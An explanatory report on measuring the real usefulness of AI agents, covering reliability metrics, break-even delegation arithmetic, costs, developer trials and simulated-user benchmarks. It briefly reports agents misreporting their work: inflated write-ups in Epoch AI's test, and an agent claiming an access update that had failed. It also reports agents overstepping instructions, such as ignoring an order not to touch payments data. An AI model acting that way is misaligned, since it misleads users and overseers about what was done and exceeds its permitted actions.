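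Even a result of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals METR's staff would have found useful. Reviewers can be strict with human work too, as the maintainers were in METR's study of code changes. The philosophy task compares models with people, but judging an argument is only a small part of research. Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that AI capabilities relevant to research are "getting harder to measure". Expert scoring of this kind is slow, and the results depend on who does it.

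*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two complete research problems that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the problems rejected both results. The test was demanding because these judges knew the problems well. However, two problems are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the judges may have been inclined to mark down answers that differed from their own.

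Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) relies less on opinion. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and compared how much each method improved on the starting point. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results enough to mislead someone who read only the write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

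### Proofs and the "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A likely cause, according to Newsroom America's summary, is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but poorly for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

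But research tasks with verifiable results now include some of the hardest problems ever posed. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents showed in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

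These results are strong evidence that agents can do more than routine work. Finding such a proof takes a long search with no fixed method. An agent can use a proof checker to test whether a finished argument is correct, but not to choose which idea to try. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, introduces a completely new construction.

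A cheap check lets agents use many attempts that fail. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If the attempts are mathematical proofs, a computer can pick out the correct one. If they are designs for new evaluations, one may well be excellent, but a researcher has to read and perhaps try out all 300 to find it. The same agent could therefore be very useful to a mathematician and nearly useless to someone designing evaluations, even if it has good ideas equally often in both fields.

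Epoch AI's test falls between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A program can measure how much a training method helps, so the task is verifiable in principle. But each check requires an experiment that costs money, and a disappointing result doesn't show whether the idea was wrong or only the details. In predicting whether an agent will help, the cost and speed of a check, and how clearly it shows what went wrong, may matter more than whether a task counts as verifiable or open-ended.

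People also contributed to the mathematical results: they chose the problems, which had stood out as important for decades, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end. The source of the central idea can also be disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for the fluid-flow problem after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. OpenAI's and METR's data suggest that agents still do poorly at choosing problems and finding promising methods, or seldom get to do so.

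There is good evidence of a large gap between time horizons and success on delegated research work in 2026, but much less evidence that the gap is growing. METR's judgment tasks are new, so there are no earlier results to compare them with, and Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI each studied a few models at a single point in time. METR earlier found similar gains on cleaner and messier tasks, which is evidence against a growing gap, although even the messier tasks were much more clearly defined than choosing a research direction. The gap could also seem to be growing only because progress in mathematics has been so visible. To establish a trend, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and have the results judged by people who don't know which model or person produced them.

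## When a given success rate is worth having: reliability, checking and cost

OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026. A researcher could save or lose hours by using an agent with that success rate, depending on how long it takes to explain each task, check the result and fix the failures.

### The break-even rule

If p is the agent's success rate on the task, delegating saves time when:

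$$\text{briefing} + \text{checking} + (1 - p) \times \text{repair} < \text{time to do the task oneself}$$

The rule counts only the person's time, assuming they can do something else while the agent works. Here are two invented cases for a task that takes a person 120 minutes.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checking | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
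| Repairing a failure | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Break-even success rate | 25% | 67% |
| Average time at 50% success | 90 minutes (saves 30) | 145 minutes (loses 25) |

Repair can take longer than the task because the person first has to work out what the agent did and undo it. If they could discard the failed work and start again, repair in the second case would take 120 minutes and the break-even rate would be 58%. When briefing and checking together take as long as the task, even an agent that always succeeds saves no time.

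Patwardhan and colleagues use a version of this rule for GDPval that leaves out the briefing. An expert lets the model try once, reviews the draft and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the figures for GPT-5. The expert needs 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to write one. Graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time.

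The model alone is about 90 times faster than the expert, but the whole process is only 1.12 times faster. On these figures, the break-even success rate is 28%. If failed drafts needed no repair, the process would be 3.56 times faster, which is the limit unless review gets quicker. The true speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56 times and depends mostly on how much of a failed draft the expert can keep, which GDPval didn't measure.

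### Errors that nobody notices

The rule so far assumes that checking finds every error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead treats checking as a choice, in which more effort catches more errors but takes more time. To include the errors that get through, let d be the probability that the result is wrong and the person notices, and u the probability that it is wrong and they don't:

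$$\text{briefing} + \text{checking} + d \times \text{repair} + u \times \text{loss} < \text{time to do the task oneself}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of the easy-to-check tasks, and the 20-minute check catches four out of five failures. Then 24% of tasks end in a failure that the check catches (d), and 6% in one that it misses (u). Briefing, checking and repair take 59 minutes on average, so delegating saves time unless an unnoticed error loses the user more than about 17 hours. Without the check, all the failures would go unnoticed, so the check is worth doing if an unnoticed error loses the user more than about 3.4 hours.

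Agents often give no sign that they have failed. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Runs that submitted a change | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

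Tasks with five submissions and no pass accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 16% of Gemini's. Gemini often ran out of steps without submitting anything, which wastes money but doesn't leave anyone a plausible wrong answer to read.

Incorrect code changes for the same task tended to be similar. In one task, the fix was to delete four lines that silently converted a user's data. On all five runs, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 misinterpreted the task as adding a warning about the conversion. Someone who runs an agent several times and trusts the most common answer would therefore accept the error. Telling GPT-5 to start by stating its understanding of the bug, or by writing a failing test, barely changed its pass rate.

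Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code. Each of the four models still edited the code in at least 60% of runs, although this test used only ten tasks.

Every model failed the same eight tasks on every run. These models are no longer the best, and some of their apparent failures may have been correct solutions, because some of the benchmark's tests reject valid ones.

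Newer models also fail without warning in office work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Of nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 67% looked complete, meaning the agent had changed some records, its last action had returned no error, and it had closed the conversation normally. In one of the other failed runs, an employee asked for better access to an internal system. The system returned an error, but the agent told the employee it had updated the access.

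### The same average with different reliability

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same few. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure that separates these cases. It is called pass^k, and it is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes c of n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is:

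$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. For example, if an agent passes three runs out of four, both runs passed in three of the six possible pairs, so pass^2 is 50%.

Two agents that both average 90% can differ in usefulness. If the first has a 90% chance on every task, its chance of passing a task eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the second always passes nine tenths of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. The agents are equally good for a single task picked at random, but the second is much better for someone who delegates the same tasks every week, because they can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

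Li, Ko and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each task and found large differences of this kind.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

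The middle column comes from the paper's task counts. The pass^20 figures stated in the paper are one to six points higher for every model here except Claude Opus 5, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks. It either passed every run or failed every run on three quarters of the tasks, compared with a fifth for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a company that wants an agent to handle requests unattended, if the company can send the tasks it always fails elsewhere. The users in these tests were simulated and cooperative, so real customers may cause more variation.

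### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, borrow a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions, which they measure with 12 metrics:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
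- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the instruction.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as by issuing a wrong refund, and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability figure averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety so that good averages can't hide rare disasters.

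Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were still inconsistent, and on GAIA their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than before. If an agent says it is 80% confident about everything and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't save the user any checking, because it doesn't show which results are more likely to be wrong.

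The lack of progress on consistency is partly a result of how the researchers define it. Their score for whether an agent gets the same result each time is:

$$C = \text{average over tasks of } (2p - 1)^2$$

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, while one that passes three times out of five scores 0.04. An agent's consistency score can therefore fall because it starts to succeed at tasks it used to fail, which most users would welcome. The study is good evidence that users still can't rely on an agent to repeat a success, but it doesn't show that agents fail as often as they used to. It also used only one harness per benchmark and only 26 tasks from τ-bench.

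### How length adds to the cost of failure

Agents can save users more time on longer tasks, but they also fail those tasks more often. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of four lengths, for 23,392 runs in total. In the standard harness, success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 59.8% at 5–30 minutes and 50.5% at 30–120 minutes. It was 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

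The type of task affected scores more than its length did. Partial-credit scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, but scores for document processing hardly changed (0.74 to 0.71). Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight actions from an agent.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They treat 30–120 minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. Their example, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should have passed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones, but it passed only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better on the longer tasks than this calculation predicts, so the published results don't support a general rule. The researchers also cut off runs that used too many steps or too much text,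 which may explain some of the failures on long tasks.

An agent's results on short tasks can be a poor guide to its results on longer ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, across 10,664 runs, success declined as tasks got longer in every task family that wasn't trivial for the model. It warns that an agent that looks dependable over eight steps may be almost certain to fail by 32.

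Wang, Bai and colleagues examined how agents fail in the HORIZON study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They lengthened tasks one step at a time in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates usually held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. They sorted failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven types.

| Type of failure | Example |
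|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails, but the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent guesses what "churned users" means instead of asking |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Accumulated error | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and later analyses reuse it |
| Memory limit | Notes about who owns which files drop out of the text the model can see |
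| Forgetting | The agent can still see an order not to touch the payments data, but ignores it |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records when an entry was created |

The first four types, which arise as the agent carries out the work, made up 72.5% of failures. The language model that sorted the failures agreed well with one human expert on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84), but two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the exact shares are uncertain. The main models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and newer agents probably get further before they fail.

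Accumulated errors make using an agent especially hard to justify under the break-even rule. A reviewer who looks only at the final analysis may not notice that the first table was wrong, and once they do, they have to redo everything that depends on it. A user who checks the first table before the agent continues does one extra check but avoids most of that repair.

### What each success costs

So far the rule has counted only people's time. Agents also cost money, including on the runs that fail:

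$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{total cost of all runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}$$

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the total cost per success must include failed attempts, recovery and review. Review alone can change which agent is cheaper. Suppose agent A costs $1 per run and succeeds 50% of the time, while agent B costs $5 per run and succeeds 80% of the time. Before review, a success costs $2 with A and $6.25 with B. If someone paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing each run, a success costs $42 with A and about $31 with B.

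Leaderboards that rank agents only by score hide differences in cost. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports that four statistically tied agents in Terminal-Bench's top ten had median costs from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. The cheapest of the four used the model with the highest price per token (the unit of text that AI companies charge for), so comparing token prices would have misled a buyer. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of 24 models on office tasks, cost per task varied about a hundredfold.

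On the business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues used, the cost ranking depends on how reliable the buyer needs a model to be. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success of all 18 models, at 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth at 29 cents. But when the researchers divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it passed all 20 times, GPT-5.4 came first at $6.80, followed by GPT-6 Astra at $7.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $9.76. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate but cost $13.30 by this measure. These estimates use list prices and leave out the cost of human review and of failures.

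For ordinary office work, the cost of running an agent often matters less than its success rate. If a failure takes two hours to repair at $60 an hour, paying an extra $2 per run is worthwhile as long as it raises the success rate by at least 1.7 percentage points. On very long tasks, the running cost can be the main consideration. GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, enough to pay for 14 hours of work at $60 an hour. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about a sixth as much per task in the same test but solved fewer tasks.

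### When a low success rate is enough

If checking is nearly free, as it is for computer-checked proofs, and users can discard failed attempts, the rule no longer needs to include repair. The average cost of a success is then the cost of one attempt, including the check, divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time produces a success for about $500. That could be a good price for finding a serious security flaw, which an agent can demonstrate with an input that reliably crashes the program. An agent's 80% or 99% time horizon hardly matters in such a search.

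Some of the earlier rankings reverse if the user has a perfect checker and can start again after a failure. Kimi K3 would then be a better choice than GPT-6 Astra for the business tasks. It was much less consistent, but it passed 94% of them at least once in 20 runs, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. A real business can rarely start again, because a failed attempt may already have caused harm, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

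Retrying also helps less when an agent keeps making the same mistake. If GPT-5's runs in Mehta's study had been independent, a 44% success rate would have given an 82% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but the actual figure was 58%.

The person who runs the agent may not be the one who checks its work. Suppose an agent sends a software project 100 reports of possible bugs, of which five are real, and each report takes a maintainer half an hour to assess. The maintainers then spend ten hours assessing reports for each real bug they find, even if the sender spent almost nothing on the reports.

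## What trials and field data show when people work with agents

To use the break-even rule, people need figures for briefing, checking and repair, and few know these for their own work. A randomized trial gets around this by measuring the total. Researchers collect a list of tasks, choose at random which ones a person may use AI for, and compare the times:

$$\text{change in time} = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

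Researchers can measure how AI affects the time tasks take by choosing at random which tasks people may use it for. Without the random choice, people would use AI mostly on tasks that suit it, and researchers couldn't tell how long those tasks would have taken otherwise. The time measured with AI includes writing prompts, waiting, reading the result, fixing it and learning the tool. It also depends on whether people use AI for the right tasks. A benchmark that runs an agent alone leaves out all of these effects on working time.

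Productivity has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score. Joel Becker of METR pointed out in a talk at the AI Engineer conference that a twofold speedup can still grow to threefold or fivefold.

### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

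Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
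| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. They misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without).

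Screen recordings showed that when allowed to use AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help.

Inexperience with the tools probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes they examined, but the trial was too small to separate them reliably.

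METR's benchmark results from the same period conflict less with the slowdown than the experts' forecasts do. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, for people who knew the code. If newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, the tasks would count as 10 to 36 hours long on the time-horizon scale. On METR's curve, with the slope used earlier (b = 0.6), an agent with a 50-minute horizon would have a 4–10% chance of finishing them. The horizon therefore gave little reason to expect that developers could hand over whole tasks, though nobody could have predicted from it that partial help would slow them down.

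The trial is good evidence about experienced people working on large, familiar projects with strict standards, using tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show what happens on new projects or unfamiliar code. Both the models and the way people use them have also changed a lot since then.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results.

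METR estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result alone rules out zero effect. The interval for the returning developers only slightly overlaps the one from the first trial, which is some evidence that AI had become more helpful to them.

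The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where they couldn't use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work the slower way, without AI.

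A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 26% of the total time, but if the developer submitted only the first eight tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

Developers often worked on something else while agents ran in parallel, so they found it hard to say how much time they had spent on each task. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

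METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more definitely that the data suggest newer models speed developers up materially. That conclusion depends partly on what developers told METR about the tasks they left out. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

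### Time saved and value gained

People now report much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

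Speed and value can differ even when everyone answers accurately, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them cheap. In a May 2026 post, METR distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI (old tasks) from the speedup on the tasks they do now (new tasks). Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two:

$$\text{speedup on old tasks} \leq \text{gain in value} \leq \text{speedup on new tasks}$$

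In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes. AI speeds up only the code changes. To value the day's work, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of code changes and takes the square root of the result, so the engineer needs some of both.

| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
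| Speedup on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Speedup on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The engineer in the first column used to write four documents and make four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. With AI, they still write four documents but make eight code changes in the same eight hours. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the engineer looks 50% faster. But the four extra code changes weren't worth doing when they took an hour each, so the gain in value is less than 50%.

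METR calls an extreme case a "Cadillac task", a task people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they could have checked in a spreadsheet. An agent may save 20 hours over building the dashboard by hand, but nobody would have spent those hours on it. As agents finish longer tasks, the gap between time saved and value could grow, making the hours of work an agent can do a poorer guide to its usefulness.

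### Estimating effort from transcripts and code

Because trials have become expensive, some researchers use records of people's past work with agents to estimate how much time the agents saved. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. She used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. She then divided the estimated time by the time each person had spent, which gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

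Deng treats these ratios as rough upper limits on the productivity gain. In a check of 34 transcripts, the language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but they tended to be too high. The method counts only ten-minute blocks in which the person typed a message, so it misses long stretches spent reading the agent's code. For one person whose code changes Deng examined, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work they wouldn't have done without AI.

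The ratios also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours of coding and spends another four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done in a day, even if every hour saved is valuable. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. METR assigned tasks one at a time in its trials, so the trials may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

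Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each of 7,524 merged changes would take an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate for each change, then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the code.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
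|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the second quarter of 2026, about one contributor-day in 12 contained more work than an unaided engineer could do in 24 straight hours, up from 1.0% at the end of 2025. The share was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, but that was only two days, so the rise since the end of 2025 is better evidence of a change.

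Epoch AI also considers its estimates an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The models estimate how long it would take to reproduce the code, and people may produce more code with AI than the job needs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, even though they were slower, so an estimate based only on their code might have shown a speedup. The Codex contributors are also unusual because they work on the agent itself.

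### What happens to a company's output

Companies can observe far more people than a trial can include. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used the engineers' earlier work, and colleagues who used neither tool, to predict how many pull requests the engineers would have merged without the agents.

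Through the end of April, the Microsoft engineers merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The engineers already had AI code completion and an agent in their editors, so the 24% is the new tools' gain over that existing setup.

When the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect (−1.1%), which is a good sign for the method. But the engineers chose to adopt the tools, perhaps because they had suitable work coming up. Pull requests also range from trivial to large, and people can merge more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

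The study also compared weeks when engineers used one of the tools with weeks when the same engineers used neither. Weeks with Copilot CLI had 25% more merged pull requests, and weeks with Claude Code had 11% more. The tools weren't assigned at random, and some divisions had much wider access to Claude Code than others, so this difference doesn't show that Copilot CLI is the better agent.

Faster coding can shift delays to code review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An agent that does well on a coding benchmark may therefore add little at a company whose reviewers are already busy.

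Results from different studies are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically uses five. It concludes that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

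### How much a more capable model helps

Most of these studies compare people with and without AI. To find out whether a better model makes people more productive, researchers have to give people different models for the same work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) did this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. It randomly assigned each of them one of 13 models or no AI, and expert graders scored their work out of seven.

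In one experiment, each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but only 4.8% for tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 6.3% reduction. Neither the 4.8% nor the 6.3% estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase made them 12.3% faster.

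These slopes are small compared with the growth in benchmark results. METR's time horizons doubled every seven months over roughly the same period. If both trends held, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5% less working time, and a 20% saving required a roughly 24-fold increase in the horizon. The comparison is rough because METR's horizons are for software tasks and Merali's participants did office work.

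When Merali had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, their quality grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored roughly 5 to 6. People who used AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, so they improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong models worse.

A grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay, so they had good reason to do better. Many could probably have earned the bonus by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged. They may not have recognised how good the answer was, or may have asked the model for something slightly different from what the graders wanted. For work like this, a benchmark that tests the model alone would overstate the benefit of switching to a better model.

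Merali's experiment probably understates what current agents add, because participants used a text chatbot with little access to tools and their tasks took only about 26 minutes on average. The slope can be much steeper with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

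Everyone in this design gets AI, so it avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work on which agents do best. Together with Merali's results, the pilot suggests that the benefit of a better model depends heavily on how much of the work people let it do.

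### Simulated users

Some benchmarks use a language model to play the person the agent works with. In τ-bench, the model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. It gets a description of what the customer wants and talks to the agent, which can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the final records match the expected ones and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

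Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers made the agent look better than it did with people.

| Share of customer messages that | GPT-4o as the customer | People |
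|---|---|---|
| Are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people often wait for the agent to ask. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study, it resembled them less overall.

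*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer.

The researchers then had people from four countries try 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. The averages were close because larger differences in opposite directions partly canceled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance probably explains part of the first difference, because the researchers had run each task only five times, and an agent can fail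 five times in a row on a task it sometimes passes.

The agent also did worse with some groups of people, which a test with a single simulated customer can't show. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

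The real participants in these studies were still playing a role, with no money or travel plans at stake, so even the 63.6% isn't a forecast of how the agent would do in a real call centre. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests something more basic, whether a simulated customer sticks to its role, and passing doesn't make the simulator realistic. A simulated customer that gives away information too early, invents facts or ends the conversation too soon changes the task without changing how the program grades the result.

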